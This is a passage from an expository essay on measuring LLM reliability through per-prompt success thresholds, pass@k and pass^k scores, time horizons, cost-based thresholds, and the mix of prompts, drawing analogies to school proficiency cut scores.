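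For 16 of the 20 models, the base model finished at least 93% of its physics attempts within the limit used in training. Reliability rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing added only 0.2 points. Across all 20 models, reach added an average of 0.3 points on physics, and never more than 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems that Yang used.

Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and only five remained after the checks. The largest group had 121 cases. The base model solved 87 of these when it had 56 more attempts, and another 22 did not recur when Yang generated the answers again. Nine differed only in the form of the answer, which left three.

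Reach depends on how it is defined, however. Yang excludes a problem from reach if the base model left any of its eight attempts unfinished. Counting such problems as unsolved when the base model never got them right would raise the reach of ProRL v2, a model with unusually long training, to 6.7 points. Other researchers have reported that prolonged training expands the set of solvable problems. But ProRL v2 trained under a tight token limit that its base model often hit, so some of those 6.7 points probably come from learning to finish within the limit.

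Yang's reliability is an average over finished attempts, so it can rise without increasing the share of prompts above a 0.9 threshold, for example if many problems move from a success probability of 0.2 to 0.3. The study does show that the token limit is one of the settings evaluators must hold fixed, because relaxing it can raise a prompt's success probability without any training.

### A case for wider reach in tool use

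Zhai, Shao and colleagues argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) that the conclusion from mathematics doesn't carry over to agents. They used 200 questions to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. Some test questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that director's nationality. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions.

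The base model scored slightly higher than the trained model in a single attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%. The trained model moved ahead at about four attempts, and with 64 attempts it solved 81 questions, compared with 77 for the base model. This reverses the crossover in mathematics, since here training lowered the average but increased the number of questions the model could solve at least once.

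The evidence that training let the model solve new questions is weak. Only six questions were solved by one model and not the other, five by the trained model and one by the base model. If each of the six had been equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, each model solved three that the other didn't. The base model may also be able to solve some of the five, since a model that solves a question 1% of the time fails all of 64 attempts more than half the time.

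Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to a shift toward strategies that the base model already used occasionally. Under their definition, which allows unlimited attempts, the base model could already solve any question that such a strategy solves. Their finding makes more sense as a change at a threshold of around one success in 64 attempts.

A second comparison in the study provides stronger evidence. Another copy of the model, trained on expert demonstrations for the same 200 questions, solved only 73 of the test questions. The model trained with reinforcement learning could solve nine questions that this copy could not, while the copy could solve one that the reinforcement learning model could not. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore preserved rare successes better than imitation did, whether or not it created new ones.

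### A business agent before and after training

A larger experiment on tool use gave a result closer to the one from mathematics. For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 simulated business tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. An attempt succeeds only if it leaves the company's records in exactly the right state. They ran each model 20 times on every task and trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on separate tasks of the same kind.

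Before training, Qwen had an average accuracy of 51.7%. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only about 11% every time, so its results were mixed on more than three-quarters of them. Training raised the average to 60.8%.

In November 2026, Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions in more detail. The difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and almost vanished at pass@20, but the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 were noticeably higher after training. They concluded that the training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

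These scores appear only in a plot, but we can estimate pass^2, which equals μ² + v, from the published averages and standard errors. Multiplying a standard error by the square root of 507 gives the standard deviation of the observed pass rates. After a correction for chance variation in the 20 runs, v is about 0.117 before training and 0.138 after.

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
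| At least one success in two (pass@2) | 65% | 71% | 6 points |
| Average accuracy | 51.7% | 60.8% | 9 points |
| Two successes in two (pass^2) | 38% | 51% | 12 points |

The gain from training is twice as large on the strictest of these scores as on the most lenient. An evaluator who looked only at pass@20 could report that the training had achieved almost nothing.

The experiment provides limited evidence about reach. The model already solved 89% of tasks at least once, which left little room for improvement on that score. Li and colleagues also trained it only on tasks with an estimated success probability of at least 0.08 and below 0.9. Training only on tasks a model sometimes solves is unlikely to teach it to solve the others.

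The gains were also uneven. Across the benchmark's five business areas, the observed pass rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Many of these changes must be luck, but 164, including both improvements and declines, were large enough to pass an approximate 95% test. Chance alone would produce about 25. A company that relies on one particular task could therefore be worse off with the trained model even though the reliable share went up.

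Thinkingbox also separates models with similar averages. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3% and Kimi-K3 57.4%. The same calculation from their standard errors gives a pass^2 of about 55% for Astra and 44% for Kimi, but a pass@2 of about 62% for Astra and 70% for Kimi. Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi by 9 points on average accuracy and by 30 points (47.5% to 17.6%) when all 20 attempts must succeed.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

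METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses success thresholds to measure the length of tasks that models can complete. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

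METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than 100 tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b).

Here t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate q:

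t(q) = H × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/b).

The newest measurements are for the 50% horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The earlier set had too few long tasks to measure such long horizons, and METR had warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

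In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes, about one-fourteenth as long. METR corrected an error in its fitting method the following month, so the exact figures may have changed.

A time horizon applies its threshold to roughly the average success rate across tasks of similar length, whereas the reliable share applies it to each task separately. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Few tasks near the 50% horizon therefore need to have a success probability near 0.5.

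The same applies to an 80% horizon. A model that averages 80% success on tasks of a given length may have a success probability of at least 0.9 on most of them or on none. A company that wants to give the model a particular hour-long task can't tell from a one-hour 80% horizon whether the model will do it reliably.

### How a stricter threshold delays the date of progress

A stricter success requirement makes the same progress appear to arrive later. Suppose a model has the two horizons estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, which imply a b of about 0.53, and that horizons double every 3.6 months while the curve keeps its shape. The table shows the horizon at each success rate and how long it would take to reach 14.5 hours.

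| Required success | Horizon now | Time until it reaches 14.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 63 minutes | 14 months |
| 90% | 14 minutes | 22 months |
| 99% | 9 seconds | 45 months |

The delay is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the two horizons. For 80%, the horizon must grow 13.8-fold, which takes 3.8 doublings. If each doubling took twice as long, every delay would double.

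The model's success rate on 14.5-hour tasks would rise gradually, from 50% now to about 77% after one year and 92% after two. An observer who requires 50% success would say that AI can already do such tasks, while one who requires 90% would not say so until almost two years later.

The last two rows extend the curve well beyond the two horizons that METR reports, which can give strange results, as the 99% row shows. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. But it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

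The assumption that the curve keeps its shape may be slightly optimistic. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about four minutes for 50% success and 37 seconds for 80%, a ratio between six and seven. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew roughly 220-fold and the 80% horizon roughly 100-fold. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if the ratio kept growing, the delay for strict users would grow too.

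The choice of tasks can shift the date as much as the choice of threshold. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold difference amounts to about 18 months. METR also says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of using automatic tests.

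## Setting the threshold for a given use, and objections to having one

Most of the thresholds so far have been round numbers such as 50%, 80% or 90%. If you know how much harm a failure would do and how much you would lose by doing without the model, you can calculate a threshold instead.

### Calculating a threshold from costs

Suppose a failure costs L and avoiding the model costs c, for example because an employee has to do the task. If the model succeeds with probability p, delegating the task to it has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. That is no more than c when

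p ≥ 1 − c/L.

If the employee's time costs $2 and a failure costs $100, the model needs a success probability of at least 0.98. If a failure costs only $4, 0.5 is enough. Rabanser and colleagues want three to five nines (0.999 to 0.99999) for high-stakes autonomous work, which would suit failures that cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as avoiding the model.

The formula assumes that the employee never makes a mistake. If the employee fails with probability h, avoiding the model costs c + hL, and the threshold falls to 1 − h − c/L. For example, if the employee gets the $100 task wrong 3% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.95.

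You also have to decide how much evidence to require, because you can only estimate p. Expected cost is linear in p, so if you only want to minimize it, you can use the posterior mean. With the uniform prior described earlier, 48 successes in 48 runs give a mean of 0.98. To be 95% confident that p is above 0.98, you need 149 successes in a row.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recommends stating both the required success rate and the strength of the evidence. In an invented example, a company will accept a billing assistant only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice. Tests give an estimate of 1.8% with an upper limit of 2.9%, so the company rejects the assistant, even though its true failure rate may well be low enough. This rule is more cautious than minimizing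 expected loss, but it makes sense for a company that must justify its decision to customers or a regulator.

### Checks, steps and retries

Users can often check a model's output before they rely on it. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, recommend checking whenever it has a lower expected cost than acting on the output directly. Suppose a check costs $0.50 and is always correct, and the employee does the task whenever the output fails the check. With the $2 and $100 costs from before, the expected cost of each option is as follows.

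| Success probability | Employee | Model, unchecked | Model, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $2.00 | $80.00 | $2.10 |
| 0.5 | $2.00 | $50.00 | $1.50 |
| 0.9 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.70 |
| 0.98 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.54 |
| 0.999 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The check lowers the threshold for using the model from 0.98 to 0.25. Above about 0.995, checking costs more than the failures it prevents.

A check that misses most failures can save more than it costs and still leave the model too expensive to use. Samani and Atkeson discuss an experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones, so it would have prevented only seven failures. If each failure costs $100, preventing seven saves $700, which justifies spending $50 on the checks. But the other 38 failures would cost $3,800,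 while an employee could do all 100 tasks for $200.

Tasks with many steps need a higher threshold for each step. If 20 independent steps must all succeed with a probability of 0.9, each step needs

p ≥ 0.9^(1/20) ≈ 0.995.

If 20 independent steps each succeeded with probability 0.9, all of them would succeed only 12% of the time. A success probability of 0.995 per step keeps the chance of any failure to at most 10%, even if the steps aren't independent, because 20 failure rates of 0.5% add up to 10%. If failures tend to happen together, a lower p may be enough.

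Retries have the opposite effect. If a checker recognises correct answers and allows five independent tries, a 99% chance of success requires

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≥ 0.99,

so p has to be only about 0.60. At that threshold, Model A's reliable share is 100%, Model B's is 80% and Model C's is 60%. At the 0.995 needed for the 20-step task, A and C both fall to 0% and B stays at 80%.

The lower threshold depends heavily on the checker. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, a model with p = 0.60 ends up correct only about 96% of the time, and reaching 99% requires a p of about 0.83. With a checker as lenient as GPT-4 was about the plans, five tries would raise the success rate from 60% to only about 64%.

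### The case for the average

If you send a model requests drawn at random from a large pool, the expected number of successes depends only on the model's average success probability. Models A, B and C would each fail on about 200 of 1,000 such requests, so none is a safer choice than the others.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the software engineering definition of reliability to LLMs, and it leads to the same conclusion. They assume that future tasks are drawn independently from the user's mix, so the chance of completing them all without a failure also depends only on the average.

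A high reliable share helps only if users can tell which prompts are above the threshold and treat them differently. Take a threshold of 0.9, which means that avoiding the model costs a tenth as much as a failure. Delegating a prompt saves c but adds an expected loss of (1 − p)L, so the gain is

c − (1 − p)L = (p − τ)L.

A user who knew every success probability would delegate only the prompts for which this is positive. The average gain over all n prompts, counting those the user keeps as zero, would be

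(L/n) Σ max(pᵢ − τ, 0) = L ∫ R(t) dt, integrated from τ to 1.

This is L times the area under the reliability curve above the threshold, just as average accuracy is the area under the whole curve.

| Model | R(0.9) | Gain from delegating everything | Gain with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | −0.1L | 0 |
| B | 80% | −0.1L | 0.08L |
| C | 60% | −0.1L | 0.03L |

Delegating every prompt loses the same amount with all three models, because the loss depends only on the average success rate. With perfect knowledge, a user saves the full 0.1L on each of Model B's 80 good prompts, but only 0.05L on each of 60 prompts with Model C, because those prompts still fail 5% of the time.

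The reliable share doesn't determine the gain. A model with p = 0.9 on 88 of 100 prompts has a reliable share of 88% at this threshold, which is higher than Model B's. But delegating those prompts gains nothing, because the expected losses equal the savings. The area above the threshold is a better guide to the model's value.

At lower thresholds, knowing the success probabilities may add little. At τ = 0.5, a user gains 0.3L per prompt by delegating every prompt to any of the three models. Knowing the probabilities perfectly would add 0.1L with Model B but nothing with A or C, because all prompts are above the threshold for those two models.

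### Telling which prompts are reliable

Users of Model B can benefit without knowing exactly which prompts it fails on. Suppose a user delegates all 80 prompts that work and also, by mistake, some of the 20 that don't. At a threshold of 0.9, delegating is still worthwhile if those mistakes include at most eight prompts, so the user has to recognise at least 12 of the 20.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a system that fails in expected ways is better than one that fails rarely but unpredictably. Whether this is true depends on how rare the unpredictable failures are. At the same threshold, a model with p = 0.98 on every prompt gives a gain of 0.08L when users delegate everything, which equals Model B's gain with perfect sorting. A model with p = 0.99 on every prompt is better than Model B and needs no sorting.

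If the same prompts recur, users can learn from repeated runs which ones are reliable. For new prompts they need another sign, such as the model's stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues measure whether this confidence is calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They also measure whether it is higher for successes than for failures. Calibration alone isn't enough, because if Model B reported 80% confidence on every prompt, it would be perfectly calibrated but users couldn't tell which prompts it was reliable on. Confidence that varied from reply to reply could help even with Model A, whose prompts all have the same success probability, because users could discard the low-confidence replies.

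People may also overestimate how well they spot failures. Zhao cites a 2024 study by Lexin Zhou and colleagues in which participants missed some of the models' errors, especially on hard questions. Models trained to follow instructions were right more often than their predecessors, but they declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers.

Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a robot planner that uses a threshold to decide when to ask for help. An LLM proposes possible next actions and scores them. KnowNo's developers use instructions with known correct actions to set a minimum score, based on a success probability that the user chooses. The robot carries out an action if it is the only one that reaches that score, and otherwise asks the user. The method guarantees the chosen probability only on average, over instructions like those used to set the score, so the probability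 of success on a particular instruction could be much lower.

Samani and Atkeson also warn that users who stop checking a kind of task won't notice if the model gets worse at it, and users who stop delegating it won't notice an improvement. They recommend continuing to test a random sample of the model's output.

### Small differences at the threshold

A threshold of 0.9 separates success probabilities of 0.89 and 0.91 but groups 0.1 with 0.89. A user deciding whether to delegate a prompt needs some cut-off, and mistakes close to it do little harm. Wrongly delegating a prompt with p = 0.89 has an expected loss of only 0.01L, compared with 0.8L for a prompt with p = 0.1. Mistakes therefore matter least on the prompts that take the most runs to classify.

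The objection is more serious when evaluators use the reliable share as a score. Raising the success probability of ten prompts out of 100 from 0.89 to 0.91 increases R(0.9) by ten percentage points, but even a user who knew every prompt's success probability would gain an average of only 0.001L per prompt. Raising the same ten prompts from 0.1 to 0.89 leaves the reliable share unchanged, but greatly helps anyone who can check the answers and retry.

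Using the area above the threshold solves the first problem, because each prompt counts in proportion to how far its success probability exceeds τ. It doesn't solve the second, because prompts at 0.1 and 0.89 still both count as zero. An evaluator who wants to measure progress on those prompts also needs the part of the curve below τ.

### Is the threshold arbitrary?

American schools have long used a similar measure. Each state sets a cut score on its tests and reports the percentage of pupils who are "proficient", meaning that they reach it. Bellwether's *Proficiency Confusion* found that the same eighth-grade pupil would count as proficient in maths in only six of the 22 states and territories it covers. States can also move the cut score. In an article for Illinois school board members, John Gatta calls proficiency a "policy construct" and describes how the state lowered its cut scores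 in August 2025, after which the proficiency rate rose sharply. A lower cut score can raise the rate even if pupils have learned nothing more.

The cut score also affects how large an improvement seems. Andrew Ho (2008), in *The problem with “proficiency”*, argued that the percentage of proficient pupils can misrepresent both trends and gaps between groups. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the cut score is at the original average, the percentage proficient rises by 4 points, from 50% to 54%. If the cut score is 1.5 standard deviations higher, it rises by only 1.4 points, from 6.7% to 8.1%.

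Gaps can also change in a misleading way. If two groups' average scores are half a standard deviation apart and the cut score is the higher group's average, their proficiency rates are 50% and 31%, a gap of 19 points. If everyone then improves by one standard deviation, the gap shrinks to 15 points, although the groups' scores are as far apart as before. The gap between two models' reliable shares could shrink in the same way as both improve.

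A threshold calculated from costs isn't arbitrary for the person who bears those costs, but a benchmark's publisher can't know every user's costs. Publishing the whole reliability curve lets users find the reliability at their own thresholds. Ho likewise recommended looking at the whole distribution of test scores.

Average accuracy doesn't avoid the choice of threshold either, because it gives every threshold equal weight. That is sensible if users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If they are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, it is more useful to average the share of prompts above the threshold over that range only. This average is 0% for Model A, 80% for Model B and 45% for Model C.

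For schools, C-SAIL, a research center that studies academic standards, recommends replacing the single cut score with an index that has as many performance categories as possible, so that improvement counts at more levels. But with enough evenly spaced categories, an index of LLM success probabilities would be almost the same as average accuracy. Evaluators who want to measure high reliability would therefore still have to decide which categories should count most.

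If evaluators report only one threshold, they should fix it before they see the results. Otherwise, they can choose whichever threshold favors the model they prefer, such as 0.75 for Model A or 0.9 for Model B. The requirement should also be hard to weaken later. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) describes the minimum competency tests that at least 29 American states required by the end of the 1970s, typically for high school graduation. Low cut scores and repeated chances to retake the tests made the requirement much less strict than it sounded. Counting a model as reliable if it passes any one of several evaluations would have the same effect.

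### Does a threshold reward work on the wrong prompts?

A developer judged by R(0.9) has an incentive to work on prompts just below 0.9. Raising ten prompts out of 100 from 0.85 to 0.95 adds one percentage point to average accuracy and ten points to the reliable share. Raising two prompts from 0 to 0.5 adds the same point to the average but nothing to the reliable share. The first improvement is more useful to someone who needs 90% reliability and can't check the answers. But developers might neglect hard prompts that matter to other users or that more work could eventually make reliable.

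Researchers who have studied the same incentive in schools call the result educational triage, in which teachers concentrate on pupils near the cut score and neglect those far below it. Much of the evidence concerns the No Child Left Behind Act, a 2001 federal law that held schools accountable for the percentage of pupils who were proficient. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found that after the law took effect, reading and mathematics scores in Chicago rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the least academically advantaged. They found the same pattern after similar local reforms in 1996.

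Other studies did not find that schools neglected the weakest pupils. Ballou and Springer (2017), in *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?*, compared mathematics results in the same grade before and after its scores began to count, which they could do because states had some choice over which grades counted while the law was being phased in. They generally found no evidence that pupils near the cut score gained at the expense of those far below it, though there were inconsistent signs that the highest achievers did worse as a result. *Status versus growth*, a study of ten years of data from North Carolina, also found little or no evidence that failing schools ignored pupils far below the cut score.

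The height of the cut score may explain some of the disagreement. In *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage*, Lauen and Gaddis (2016) found that the gaps between low achievers and pupils near grade level widened after North Carolina made its standards stricter, in 2006 for mathematics and in 2008 for reading. This fits their hypothesis that schools have less reason to help the weakest pupils when the standard is further out of reach. Neal and Schanzenbach also compared programs with stricter and looser requirements.

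The school evidence shows that triage is a risk but not inevitable, and that a higher threshold may make it worse. This evidence is only a rough guide to LLM development. Teachers have to divide their time between pupils, whereas one training run can improve a model on easy and hard prompts together. But a developer can identify which prompts are just below the threshold much more precisely than a teacher can identify such pupils, and can train on those prompts.

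Publishing the whole curve weakens this incentive because it shows progress on hard prompts. In the example above, raising two prompts from 0 to 0.5 would add two percentage points to R(0.5). Using the area above the threshold also helps a little, because a developer would get almost no credit for moving a prompt from 0.89 to 0.91 and much more for moving it from 0.91 to 1.

### The mix of prompts

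A benchmark usually gives every prompt the same weight, but users send some requests far more often than others. Software engineers describe this with an operational profile, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define as the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. If a fraction wᵢ of a user's requests are prompt i, the share of that user's requests above the threshold is

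R_w(τ) = Σ wᵢ 1{pᵢ ≥ τ},

and the user's average success rate is Σ wᵢpᵢ.

The mix of prompts can matter as much as the threshold. Model C succeeds with probability 0.95 on 60 prompts and 0.575 on the other 40, but a user might send mostly one kind or the other.

| Requests from Model C's 60 strong prompts | Average success rate | R_w(0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 20% |
| 60%, as in the benchmark | 80% | 60% |
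| 95% | 93% | 95% |

The model is the same in each of these rows. By comparison, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 on the original benchmark raises the reliable share from 60% to 100%. Model A's reliable share is the same for every user, because all its prompts have the same success probability.

Zhao therefore argues that evaluators should assess LLM reliability for specified users and conditions of use. In one of Zhao's examples, taken from tests by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first set and 10% resembled the second, the user could expect about 87% of the answers to be right. If the proportions were reversed, the figure would be about 59%.

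Making 100 rarely used prompts reliable could raise a model's reliable share on a benchmark but help users less than fixing one prompt that they send every day. The same is true of faults in ordinary software. In 1984, Adams studied nine large IBM products and found that about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

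Many benchmarks contain difficult prompts because their designers want to expose weaknesses. Zhao compares such tests to driving practice, where an instructor repeats the hardest manoeuvres, rather than a driving exam, which is meant to resemble ordinary driving. A model's reliable share on a deliberately hard benchmark could therefore be much lower than its share on everyday requests. Evaluators can sometimes correct for this by weighting each prompt's result to match actual use, but they can't correct for kinds of request that the benchmark leaves out.

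Users also differ in what they count as a failure and how much it costs them. For a billing assistant, one company might accept a transfer to a human employee as a success, and another might not. Costs can vary between prompts too, so a single threshold may be too simple even for one user. If a failure on prompt i costs Lᵢ and avoiding the model costs cᵢ, the threshold for that prompt is τᵢ = 1 − cᵢ/Lᵢ. With perfect knowledge, the gain per request is then

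Σ wᵢLᵢ max(pᵢ − τᵢ, 0).

Zhao's argument shows that both the reliable share and the average can mislead a user whose requests differ from those in the benchmark. It isn't a reason to prefer the reliable share to the average. The requirement in the billing example limits the average rate of serious failures across all conversations, so a company could meet it even if the assistant always failed on one rare type of dispute.

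Operational profiles are difficult to measure. Zhao notes that privacy rules limit what companies can record, that some groups of users send few requests, and that only some people give feedback. Usage also changes over time. When the frequencies are uncertain, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles. If a company knows only that 50% to 70% of its requests resemble Model C's strong prompts, it can report that range as the share of its requests that reach a success probability of 0.9.
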